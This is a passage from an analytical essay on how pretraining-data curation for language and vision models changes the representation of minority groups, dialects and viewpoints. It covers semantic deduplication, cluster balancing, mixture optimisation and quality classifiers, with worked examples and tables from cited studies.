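Deleting documents near a cluster's centre can raise a minority view's share of the data. Suppose a cluster about lending has 900 posts supporting the cap, all at (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), and 100 opposing it, all at (0.9, 0.1, −0.2). The centre is at (0.9, 0.1, 0.16), which is 0.04 from the supporting posts and 0.36 from the opposing ones. If a developer keeps only the third of the posts farthest from the centre, all the deleted posts are supporting ones, and the opposing share rises from 10% to 30%. Real posts differ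 in many other ways, so the effect would be weaker.

The same rule can also work against a minority. D4 ranks documents by their distance to the nearest cluster centre and removes the closest, so a compact cluster loses more of its documents than a loose one. If a tradition's prayers follow a set form and make up their own cluster, most of them lie close to its centre. D4 could delete most of them even if no two were similar enough to count as duplicates under SemDeDup.

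Tirumala and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on data chosen by D4. It reached the same perplexity as a baseline model trained on randomly chosen data in 20% fewer training steps, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher. But D4 always made perplexity worse on ordinary web pages. It rose most on the pages most similar to the rest of the training data, which the baseline model had predicted best.

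The team argue that perplexity on web pages is a poor guide to a model's ability, and they found that better perplexity even went with slightly lower accuracy on the tasks. That argument is good if the aim is accuracy, but the result is worrying for representation. Pruning by embedding can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web writing while its test scores improve. The web pages weren't labelled by author, so nobody knows whose writing the model became worse at predicting.

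### Effects on image-text models

The most direct evidence on how semantic deduplication affects groups of people comes from models trained on captioned images. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with descriptions. They trained one model on the 375 million image-caption pairs still available from LAION-400M, a collection drawn from Common Crawl, and another on the half that remained after SemDeDup. CLIP models do not answer moral or political questions, so the study tests how well they recognise and retrieve pictures of different people.

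Standard test scores hardly changed. The right label was among the model's top five guesses for 89.7% of ImageNet pictures, down from 89.9%, and none of the five other scores the team highlights fell by more than 0.4 percentage points.

They looked for differences between groups using FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers labelled people by 52 occupations and other roles, and by apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each role, they measured recall, the fraction of people in that role whom the model labelled correctly. The disparity is the difference in recall between two groups. If a model recognises 80% of male-presenting guitarists and 70% of female-presenting ones, the disparity for guitarists is 0.10.

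The table gives the average disparity over all roles and the disparity for the worst role. The last column shows results for a third model, trained on data deduplicated with a modified version of SemDeDup.

| Groups compared | Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| | Worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
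| | Worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| | Worst role | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| | Worst role | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |

With SemDeDup, the average gender disparity rose by 9% and the worst by 14%. For skin tone, the average disparity rose by 12%, but the disparity for the worst role fell by 3%. Age disparities fell by up to 14%.

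In a second test, Slyman and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of cropped faces, with 240 phrases such as "a photo of a smart person" and checked who appeared in the first 1,000 results. With the full-data model, the less favoured gender appeared roughly 15% less often than its share of the collection would predict. With the SemDeDup model, the shortfall was about 20%. For race, the most favoured group's advantage shrank a little, but the least favoured group's shortfall grew.

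These changes are modest. Average gender disparity rises by about one percentage point of recall, and the tables compare only one model per dataset, so they don't show how much two models trained on the same data would differ. The gender finding is the most believable because every measure in both tests moved the same way. The findings on skin tone and age are weaker evidence of any general pattern.

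The team also checked whether deduplication changes who is in the data by running SemDeDup on FACET's own labeled photographs, with ten different random starts. The share of people outside the largest gender group fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, so they were retained at about 95% of the majority's rate. The shares of the minority skin-tone and age groups also fell by about a percentage point. But the CLIP models were trained on LAION, which has no such labels. The study therefore shows a change in the composition of one dataset and a change in models trained on another. It is plausible but unproven that a similar change in LAION's composition caused the change in the models.

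### Choosing survivors for balance

Since the survivor rule barely affects accuracy, Slyman and colleagues replaced it with one meant to keep pictures of a wider range of people. They wrote three captions for each of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. CLIP embeds captions and pictures in the same space, so they could average the three caption embeddings for each combination and measure how closely any picture matched it.

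The FairDeDup method goes through each cluster one group of near-duplicates at a time. It keeps a running average of how well the pictures kept so far match each description. For each group, it finds the description with the lowest average and keeps the picture that best matches it. Suppose the pictures kept so far from a cluster of doctors average 0.26 for "man" and 0.20 for "woman". If the next group has three near-duplicates that score 0.18, 0.24 and 0.21 for "woman", FairDeDup keeps the one that scores 0.24.

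The method restarts its running averages in each cluster. Otherwise it could make up for a shortage of women among the doctors by keeping more women among the nurses, and the data would be balanced overall but still reflect a stereotype.

FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on most of the measures, and its worst gender disparity, 0.298, was slightly below that of the full-data model. Its average disparity between middle-aged and younger people was worse than that of either SemDeDup or the full-data model. In the test on FACET's photographs, it recovered a little under 40% of the share that minority gender and age groups had lost under SemDeDup, and nearly three-quarters of the loss for skin tone. It could not recover everything, partly because it has to keep a picture from each set of duplicates even if they all show men.

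Another limit is that FairDeDup balances groups only within clusters. If k-means puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, it has nothing to balance in either. Slyman and colleagues also point out that the method inherits the embedding model's representation of what a woman or an older person looks like, and that FACET's labels are strangers' guesses about the people in the photographs.

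Applying this to text would be harder. A developer could write descriptions such as "a post that opposes a cap on payday loan interest" and favour documents that match whichever description has the lowest average similarity. But with ordinary embeddings, a post supporting the cap would match that description nearly as well, so the method would need embeddings that distinguish between viewpoints.

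### Stable topics and unstable viewpoints

Li and colleagues' evidence for text looks reassuring. The table gives the topic entropy of their corpus at each stage. The maximum for 26 topics is 4.70 bits.

| Stage | Topic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| After rules | 4.419 |
| After the first quality filter | 4.428 |
| After MinHash deduplication | 4.427 |
| After semantic deduplication | 4.417 |
| After the second quality filter | 4.330 |
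| After final sampling | 4.295 |

The two rounds of deduplication removed 72% of the documents, yet entropy fell by only 0.01 bits. Nearly all of the later decline came from selecting documents for their content. So deduplication at this scale doesn't necessarily concentrate a corpus on a few subjects.

It could still change the balance of views within each subject. The entropy of topics and views together splits into two parts:

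$$H(T,V) = H(T) + H(V \mid T)$$

T is a document's topic and V is its view. H(T) is the topic entropy that Li and colleagues measured. H(V | T) measures how evenly views are spread within topics, and calculating it requires labelling documents by view.

A hypothetical corpus has 1,000 posts on payday loans and 1,000 on school meals. On each topic, 900 posts take view A and 100 take view B. If both topics have the same pattern of copying, deduplication shrinks them equally, so topic entropy stays at exactly 1 bit regardless of how the balance of views changes.

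| | Posts per topic | H(T) | H(V given T) | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 10% |
| A is 90 articles copied ten times | 190 | 1 bit | 1.00 bits | 53% |
| B is five texts copied twenty times | 905 | 1 bit | 0.05 bits | 0.6% |

Topic entropy can miss even a change in the mix of topics. If religion and sport swapped shares of the data, entropy would stay the same, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares.

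Li and colleagues also looked at vocabulary, which might be a better guide to dialect. In samples of 50 million documents, they counted distinct short sequences of words and divided by the total number of sequences. This ratio rose after semantic deduplication, which they take as a gain in diversity. But the deduplicated sample contained about 7% less text, and a smaller total raises the ratio by itself. The number of distinct sequences fell slightly, from 4.89 million to 4.73 million, and we can't tell from the count whether the lost wording came from templates or from people who write in an unusual way.

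### What repetition is worth

Deduplication normally discards the number of copies each document had. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) kept that number when they built *FineWeb2*, a corpus in more than a thousand languages. They removed duplicates with MinHash, recorded the size of each group of near-copies, and later used those sizes to decide how often to repeat the surviving documents.

An earlier scheme had repeated the most-copied documents most, up to ten times for those with more than 1,000 duplicates. Penedo and colleagues instead checked whether more copies meant better text, by measuring what share of documents in each duplicate-group size their quality filters rejected. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of documents with no duplicates and of those with very many. Text with a moderate number of copies did best, and most of the other languages they checked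 showed a similar pattern.

They used these rejection rates to weight the documents. Documents from the group size with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times, those from sizes with above-average rates appear once, and the rest appear between one and ten times. Models trained on the reweighted data generally scored higher.

Weights like these can partly or fully undo the effect of deduplication on the lending posts. Suppose that groups of ten or twenty duplicates each get a weight of 10, and posts without duplicates get a weight of 1. If A was 90 articles copied ten times, the weighted data has 900 A posts and 100 B posts, which returns B's share to 10%. If B was five form letters, the weighted data has 900 A posts and 50 B posts, which raises B's share from 0.6% to 5.3%.

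The weights still don't measure public opinion, because they depend on which documents the filters rejected. Those filters use features such as repeated words and the number of common words on a page. If a community's most widely shared texts tend to fail those rules, its repetition counts for less than another community's. Penedo and colleagues chose the scheme because it raised test scores, and they acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity.

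Whether a model treats two texts as repeats also depends on its size. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered each of 1,000 educational web texts by adding typing errors, dropping words, changing the capitals, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradients of the original and altered versions, as Yang did with dialects. In small models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated texts. They were increasingly similar in larger and more capable models, so repeats of meaning act more like exact copies as models improve.

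Kazdan and colleagues express the effect as a reduced sample size. If n documents are drawn evenly from K distinct meanings, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when documents with the same meaning push the model in more similar directions. Take 1,000 documents that express 100 meanings. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1, they are worth about 500 independent documents, and for a strong one with ρ = 0.9 they are worth about 100.

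The team could not afford to train models large enough to test this with real paraphrases, so they trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case. A limited supply of distinct documents hurt the larger models more. The team also found that close neighbours become more common in very large corpora than trends from smaller ones would predict, and that this happens about ten times sooner in synthetic text. Developers who train bigger models on more synthetic data therefore have more reason to deduplicate by meaning.

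The argument for semantic deduplication is about learning efficiently, and it does not carry over neatly to values. A hundred paraphrases of one opinion may teach a model little more than the first one does, but each still pushes the model in much the same direction. If a model's stance follows the balance of opinion in its data, as the correlation found by Ceron and colleagues suggests, removing 99 of the paraphrases could change that stance with almost no loss of knowledge. No one has trained two language models on the same corpus, one with semantic deduplication and one without, and compared their answers to political or moral questions.

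Kazdan and colleagues did not test opposing opinions or dialects either. Yang found that AAL and standard English versions of a problem had less similar gradients than two unrelated problems, which looks like what Kazdan and colleagues saw in small models, where surface form dominated. That difference might disappear in larger models, which would weaken the argument that a model learns more from having both versions. There would still be a case for keeping AAL so that the model can read and write it.

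Semantic deduplication across all languages at once could delete most of the text in some languages if the embedding model places translations close together. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script combinations in their corpus, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. They deduplicated each language separately, so a Bible chapter in a small language was never compared with the English version.

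## Balancing and weighting clusters

Deduplication changes each group's share of the data as a side effect, but developers also change these shares deliberately by choosing how many documents to take from each cluster. Some balance the data by capping large clusters, so that shopping pages don't crowd out everything else. Others train small models on many mixtures and pick the mixture that gives the best test scores. Both methods act on whole clusters, so the share of a dialect or religious tradition depends on which clusters its documents are in.

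### Capping the large clusters

Cluster-balanced sampling means drawing training documents so that large clusters do not dominate small ones. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, proposed a version that other teams have since adopted. The developer picks a target size N and looks for a cap n, the most documents that any one cluster may contribute. A cluster with fewer than n documents contributes all of them. If cluster i has $s_i$ documents, the best cap is the whole number that minimises

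$$\left|\,N - \sum_i \min(n, s_i)\,\right|$$

Suppose a dataset has clusters of 800, 150 and 50 documents, and the target is 300 documents in total. Capping each cluster at 100 gives 100 + 100 + 50 = 250, which is too few. A cap of 125 gives 125 + 125 + 50 = 300. The smallest cluster keeps all its documents, and its share of the data rises from 5% to 17%, while the largest cluster's share falls from 80% to 42%.

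| Target | Cap | Taken from each cluster | Smallest cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | None | 800, 150, 50 | 5% |
| 600 | 400 | 400, 150, 50 | 8% |
| 300 | 125 | 125, 125, 50 | 17% |
| 150 | 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 33% |

The smallest cluster has 50 documents, so the developer can make the clusters equal only by cutting the data to 150 documents in total.

### A cluster of one's own

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 documents come from one religious tradition, and that k-means has put all of them in the largest cluster. With a target of 300, the developer keeps 125 of that cluster's 800 documents. If the developer chooses them at random, about six of the 40 remain, and balancing has cut the tradition's share from 4% to 2%, even though the tradition had fewer documents than the smallest cluster.

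If k-means had instead given the tradition its own cluster, the sizes would be 760, 150, 50 and 40. The cap would be 105, so all 40 documents would be kept, and the tradition would make up 13% of the data.

A short formula covers both cases. Let $w_c$ be the share of the training data that the developer takes from cluster c, and let $q_{g,c}$ be group g's share of the documents in that cluster. If the developer samples at random within clusters, the group's new share is

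$$p_g' = \sum_c w_c \, q_{g,c}$$

The tradition makes up 5% of the largest cluster, which supplies 42% of the data, and 5% of 42% is 2%.

A group's share of the reweighted data is a weighted average of its shares in the clusters, so it can never exceed the highest of them. If AAL makes up 3% of one cluster and less of every other, no set of weights can raise its overall share above 3%. Clusters mostly follow topic, so reweighting them mostly changes the balance of topics.

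### Hierarchical k-means

Capping works poorly with ordinary k-means, which places more centres where documents are crowded together. If a third of a crawl is shopping pages, k-means might give shopping hundreds of clusters and a small religion none. Taking equal numbers from every cluster would then still produce a lot of shopping pages. Vo and colleagues dealt with this by clustering the clusters:

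1. Run k-means on all the embeddings, with a very large number of clusters.
2. Treat the cluster centres as a new, smaller dataset. Crowded regions are less crowded in this dataset, because one centre now stands for many documents.
3. Run k-means on the centres with fewer clusters, and repeat for several levels.
4. Starting with the broadest clusters, use the cap formula to divide the target among them. Then use it again to divide each cluster's allocation among the smaller clusters inside it, and continue down to the lowest level.
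5. Draw documents from the lowest-level clusters.

The lower levels can preserve a group that has no broad cluster of its own. Suppose the cluster of 800 contains three smaller clusters of 500, 260 and 40, and the smallest is the tradition. Dividing the allocation of 125 among them caps each at about 42 documents, so all 40 of the tradition's documents are kept and it again has 13% of the data. This works only if the embedding model separates the tradition from its neighbours at some level.

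Vo and colleagues tried the method on web images, satellite images and text. Models trained on the balanced data did better than models trained on uncurated data, and at least as well as those trained on hand-curated data.

*MarineSet* (Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 41 years of underwater recordings from 48 microphones in American waters. It reduced these to 3,000 hours with four levels of clustering, from 6,000 clusters down to 10. The selection wasn't balanced by location, but the selected recordings were spread more evenly geographically than the originals, presumably because different waters sound different.

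Ship noise can be difficult to tell from the background, so the team did not trust the clusters to preserve it. Instead, they used ships' position broadcasts to find recordings made near each vessel, and limited how much any one vessel could contribute. A developer who wanted to protect AAL would also need a method other than clustering, such as a dialect classifier, because embeddings of AAL and standard English are so close.

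Hummel and colleagues also chose the recordings nearest to each cluster's centre instead of sampling at random. Applied to text, that rule could remove all 40 of the tradition's documents from the cluster of 800.

### When the small clusters run out

Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, tested the method on 350 million small images cut from microscope slides of human tissue. Two dense regions held about two-thirds of the images. Any selection of more than 1% of the data was still badly unbalanced because the smallest broad clusters ran out of images.

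Chen and colleagues also found that balancing one level of the hierarchy left almost the greatest possible imbalance at the other level they examined. For example, a text corpus might have a broad religion cluster containing two narrow clusters and a broad shopping cluster containing 18. If the developer balances the broad clusters, religion gets 50% of the data, and each narrow religion cluster gets nine times as much as each narrow shopping cluster. If the developer balances the narrow clusters instead, religion gets 10%. Chen and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the shape of the hierarchy, so the developer has to decide which kind of balance matters.

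Balancing alone did not improve the models. The table compares accuracy on small image regions with a whole-slide score, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | How they filled each training batch | Image regions | Whole slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | At random | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Balanced 10% | At random | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Balanced 10% | Equally from every broad cluster | 82.0 | 83.3 |

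Scores rose only when every batch contained the same number of images from each broad cluster, which meant repeating images from small clusters more often. Doing this with text would give a small tradition with its own cluster a larger share of the training data, but the model would see the same few documents over and over.

In one medical study, balancing clusters did worse than random selection. Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, compared ways of selecting about 4,500 CT scans and their reports from a pool of 35,000. They scored the resulting models from 0 to 1 on how well they identified 30 medical findings. Vo and colleagues' clustering method scored 0.605, while random selection scored 0.648. Patsatzi and colleagues' own method, which chose the scans and reports most similar to a trusted reference set,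 scored 0.742.

They then evened out the diseases in the reference set. Average scores on the ten rarest findings fell by 8% to 10%, although one would expect balancing to raise them. The team suspect that balance in the reference set does not necessarily carry over to the scans selected for their similarity to it. If they are right, a developer who matched web pages to a reference set with equal numbers of Christian, Muslim and Hindu texts could not assume that the selected pages would be balanced too.

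Data selection can improve test scores without balancing the data. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a method for selecting satellite images. Training on the selected 1% of the archive gave better results than training on all of it on nearly every test. Tree cover fell from 32% of the labelled images to 20%, but apart from a few such classes, the selection roughly kept the archive's proportions. The gains seem to have come mostly from choosing better images within each class.

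### Giving more to varied clusters

The cap formula considers only a cluster's size. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, used variety instead. For each cluster j they measured the average distance from its centre to the 20 nearest other centres, and the average distance from its members to its own centre. They multiplied the two to get a complexity score, then turned the scores into shares of the target:

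$$C_j = d_{\text{inter},j} \cdot d_{\text{intra},j}, \qquad P_j = \frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ, set to 0.1 in the paper, controls how strongly the shares favour complex clusters. Suppose two clusters have 500 documents each and the target is 300. One is isolated and varied, with distances of 0.5 and 0.4, so its score is 0.20. The other is close to its neighbours and uniform, with distances of 0.2 and 0.2, so its score is 0.04. The varied cluster gets 83% of the target, about 250 documents, and the uniform one gets about 50.

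Within each cluster, Abbas and colleagues kept the items farthest from the centre, as in the second round of D4. They noted that earlier work had dropped typical examples at a single rate across a whole image dataset, which made the classes much less balanced and the models worse. They removed duplicates from a set of 440 million captioned images, then used their own method to cut it to 112 million. A model trained on the smaller set, using about 27% as much compute, reached 65.4% on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for a model trained on the full set.

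Having its own cluster therefore protects a religious tradition less under this rule. A uniform cluster of set prayers gets a small allocation, and D4 would also thin it out. A community of similar size that published sermons, recipes and local news might get far more if those pages formed one loose cluster, though k-means would more likely split them by topic.

### Income and geography in vision models

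Vision researchers have tested whether models work equally well for people in different places, which gives some indication of how curation affects underrepresented groups. One common test uses Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects. *DINOv2* (2023), Meta's paper on its vision model, used a version with 16,073 photographs from 289 homes in 54 countries. The model recognised 67.4% of objects in low-income homes and 90.5% in high-income homes.

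That gap is not evidence against balanced sampling, because DINOv2 used web pictures selected for their similarity to those in existing curated collections. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025), an earlier paper by Hummel's team, explains that the first image pipeline of this kind worked this way, and that hierarchical k-means came in a follow-up.

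The training data for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, included images chosen by hierarchical k-means. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model performed a little over 14% worse on images from Africa than on images from Europe, compared with a gap of over 17% for DINOv2. It still performed 23% worse on images from the poorest homes than on those from the richest. DINOv3 is also much larger than DINOv2 and uses a different training method, so it is unclear how much of the small improvement came from balancing.

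*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, balancing captioned pictures by the words in their captions instead of by embeddings. The earlier English version of the method started with a list of 500,000 concepts from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet, and counted how many captions matched each one. It kept every picture for concepts with fewer matches than a set threshold. For more common concepts, each picture's chance of being selected was the threshold divided by the number of matches. With a threshold of 170,000, a concept with 1.7 million matches gave each of its pictures a 10% chance. A picture that matched several concepts stayed if it was selected for any of them.

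For other languages they made separate lists and thresholds. When they applied the English threshold everywhere, it was too high for languages with fewer pictures, and common concepts dominated the data. Setting a threshold for each language raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7% and the multilingual scores by at most 1.3 points. A caption must match an entry on the list to be selected, so captions whose terms are all missing from Wikipedia and WordNet are excluded.

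They then compared models trained on English data with models trained on worldwide data. GLDv2 tests landmark recognition, and GeoDE tests recognition of everyday objects photographed in six world regions.

| Training data | Picture-caption pairs seen | Dollar Street | GLDv2 | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% |
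| Worldwide | 29 billion | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% |

With the amount of training held constant, worldwide data raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points but did not improve accuracy on household objects on the main Dollar Street measure. Both datasets were balanced by concept, so this comparison tests the effect of adding languages, not of balancing. The Dollar Street scores are also averages over all homes, so they could hide a change in the gap between rich and poor homes.

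One likely reason for the difference is that tourists post pictures of landmarks, while few people post pictures of the stove in a poor household. *DataComp* (2023) notes that Dollar Street includes homes with no internet access. If a kind of picture is missing from the crawl, reweighting the clusters cannot add it.

These results apply only partly to text. Curation still can't supply missing material, such as the writing of people who post little. But balancing by cluster should do less for opinions than for places. A kitchen in Malawi looks different from one in Sweden, so an embedding model has a fair chance of separating them. It has much less chance of separating two opinions on the same policy.

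### Choosing a mixture by test score

Developers who want higher scores have little reason to insist on balance. They can search for the most useful mixture, as the Olmo developers did. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, introduced the method behind much of this work. They applied it to 17 sources in the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, scientific papers, computer code and emails:

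1. Draw 512 random mixtures of the sources and train a tiny model, with one million parameters, on a billion tokens of each.
2. Measure how well each tiny model predicts text from the Pile's web-crawl portion, and fit a regression that predicts this result from the mixture.
3. Use the regression to score a very large number of untried mixtures, which takes seconds, and average the best 100.
4. Train the large model on that average.

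The regression's ranking of 64 new mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ranking of models a thousand times larger. The chosen mixture averaged 47.3% on 14 tests, compared with 45.1% for the mixture the Pile's creators picked by hand and 46.8% for web pages alone.

Liu and colleagues centered their random mixtures on the sources' actual sizes so that very small sources would not get large weights. This is practical because a small source soon runs out of text, but it also means that the search rarely tries mixtures in which a small source has a large share. They warn in their ethics statement that the chosen mixture may underrepresent some sources, and that a model may then perform poorly or produce biased results on them.

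A web crawl does not come divided into sources. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, used clusters instead. They started with the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl made by NVIDIA, and proceeded as follows:

1. Embed the documents and sort them into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
2. Score the clusters with classifiers for quality, educational value, information and advertising, and keep the best 240.
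3. Merge clusters whose centres are close together, which left 16, and add five existing collections, such as educational web pages and Python code.
4. Train models with 350 million parameters on 64 mixtures of these 21 clusters, and fit a regression that predicts test scores from the mixture.
5. Use the regression to find promising new mixtures, train on 32 of them, and refit. Repeat with 16 more.
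6. Choose the mixture with the best predicted score.

The models had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the mixture determined only a further 40 billion. Diao and colleagues optimised the mixture for three tests: PIQA, on everyday physical tasks; ARC-Easy, on school science; and HellaSwag, on choosing the most plausible continuation of a description of an ordinary activity.

The baseline in the CLIMB experiment gave every cluster equal weight, so the results also show how equal weights compare with optimised ones. A model with a billion parameters averaged 57.9% on the tests with equal weights, 59.4% with a mixture chosen by RegMix, and 60.4% with one chosen by CLIMB. A developer who judges data by these tests would give up equal weights for CLIMB's 2.5-point gain.

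### What the tests reward

The best mixture depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix to find mixtures for two popular tests, MMLU (a large set of exam questions) and HellaSwag. They capped each topic, format or cluster at 6.5 times its original share.

| Test | Topics that gained most | Formats that gained most |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Science and technology, then history and health | Academic writing, question-and-answer forums |
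| HellaSwag | Home and hobbies, fashion and beauty | Tutorials |

A developer who optimises for MMLU therefore trains on more text by people who write academic papers, while one who optimises for HellaSwag trains on more text by people who write about sewing or make-up. Those groups differ in education, gender and probably outlook, although Wettig and colleagues did not study who wrote the text.

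When optimised for both tests together, reweighting the k-means clusters raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.2%. Reweighting topics raised it to 53.7%, but accuracy on Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.8%. That drop could be noise, since reweighting the clusters raised the Social IQa score slightly. Still, average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at the questions most closely related to how people treat one another.

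Diao and colleagues had GPT-4o read 100 documents from each CLIMB cluster and list its main topics. Four clusters received most of the final weight.

| Cluster | Main topics | Among the four largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Biology, genetics, astronomy, climate science | Yes |
| 9 | Earth sciences, space science, scientific collaboration | Yes |
| 18 (synthetic educational text) | Revolution, parliament, efficiency, communication, animal behaviour | Yes |
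| 19 (educational web pages) | History, culture, economy, energy, market, policy | Yes |
| 14 | Geography, government, organization, religion, agriculture, economy, civilizations | No |

Religion appears in only one of the 21 lists, between organization and agriculture, which suggests encyclopedic writing about religions more than sermons or prayers. Personal opinion, family life and sport appear in none of the lists. Some writing on these topics may have been in the 760 clusters that the quality classifiers rejected, and some may remain in clusters with other labels, since GPT-4o named only four to seven topics for each cluster.

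Suppose sermons make up 3% of cluster 14 and appear nowhere else. If all 21 clusters were weighted equally, sermons would make up 0.14% of the data. If the search gave cluster 14 a weight of 1%, they would make up 0.03%.

Using MMLU's humanities section as the target, Diao and colleagues found that optimisation did not restore the weight given to religious text. The most important clusters were 19, 11 (communication, biography, history, society and policy) and, surprisingly, 7, which is mostly physics. When the target was the science section, two clusters received 97% of the weight.

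These weights are more uneven than they would be in ordinary pretraining. Diao and colleagues deliberately favoured mixtures that concentrate on a few clusters, and their models had already learned from a much larger body of text. When they built a dataset for training a model from scratch, they needed a more even mixture.

RegMix and CLIMB both select text that helps a model on the chosen target, and neither selects for a political party or a religion. Most of these tests have one accepted answer per question, which favours explanation and instruction over testimony and argument. The Atlanta church's post would raise its cluster's weight only if training on it helped a model answer questions about science or household tasks. The selected text may therefore contain more descriptions of moral traditions by outsiders than arguments for them by believers. This is an inference, because none of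 these teams asked their models moral or political questions. Liu and colleagues' linear regression also provides some evidence against it, since more philosophy papers in the mixture appeared to help models predict every other source.

Liu and colleagues note that the method's target can be prediction error on any kind of text. A developer could therefore take a sample of sermons, or of posts in AAL, and search for the mixture that best prepares a model to predict them. The search could then raise the weight of the clusters that contain such writing, up to a limit set by how much of those clusters the writing makes up.

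## Quality classifiers and the text they are trained to prefer

Cluster weights determine how much training data comes from each subject, but developers still have to choose pages within a subject. They usually take the pages that score highest on a quality classifier, which is trained on examples of good text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses six such classifiers, and by "quality" it means only a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. A page can therefore score badly because it is spam or because it doesn't resemble the developer's examples of good text.

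### Where the judgment enters

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 compared web pages with a reference collection. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the method. The developers already had WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to distinguish WebText from raw Common Crawl by the words on each page. Each page got a score s between 0 and 1, which was higher if the page looked more like WebText. They then kept pages at random, and their rule amounts to this probability:

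$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-s)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 9$$

A page that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept, compared with 2.6% for a page that scores 0.5 and 0.2% for a page that scores 0. A lower α keeps more pages. With a similar filter, *The Pile* (2021) reports keeping 24% of pages at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. It uses α = 3 because that setting gave the amount of text needed.

Using WebText as the standard for good text means relying on Reddit users' votes to judge quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that in 2016 these users were 71% male, 43% liberal and 19% conservative. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top.

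FineWeb-Edu relies on a language model's opinion instead. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built it in three steps:

1. Llama 3 rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. The team trained a linear regression to predict these ratings from the pages' embeddings.
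3. They scored all 15 trillion tokens of their web corpus, FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%.

Here, what counts as quality depends on the prompt, how Llama applies it, and the cut-off. It also depends on the embedding, which mostly reflects topic, so a linear score computed from it will probably favor some topics over others.

The third filter, DCLM-fasttext, comes from DataComp-LM, a project for comparing training datasets. It scores a page by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Wettig and colleagues describe its reference text as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The rest comes from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter's standard of good text is therefore largely the style of an AI assistant that OpenAI had already shaped through post-training.

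Each design would score the Atlanta church's post on payday loans by a different criterion. One would score it highly if it read like a popular link on Reddit, another if Llama would rate it as useful in a school, and the third if it resembled a chatbot's explanation. None of them measures whether the post's argument is sound.

Presentation alone can change whether a classifier accepts a document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and scored them again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. About 7% of the documents they evaluated went from rejected to accepted. Authors who already write like an encyclopedia have this advantage without any reformatting.

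### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing the GPT-3 filter scores highly, but web pages rarely come with facts about their authors. So they collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, whose addresses link the articles to census data. They built a copy of the GPT-3 filter, using Wikipedia, books and the open copy of WebText as examples of good text and a sample of Common Crawl as the contrast.

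They fitted a regression to the average scores of 968 schools to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. Scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
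| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

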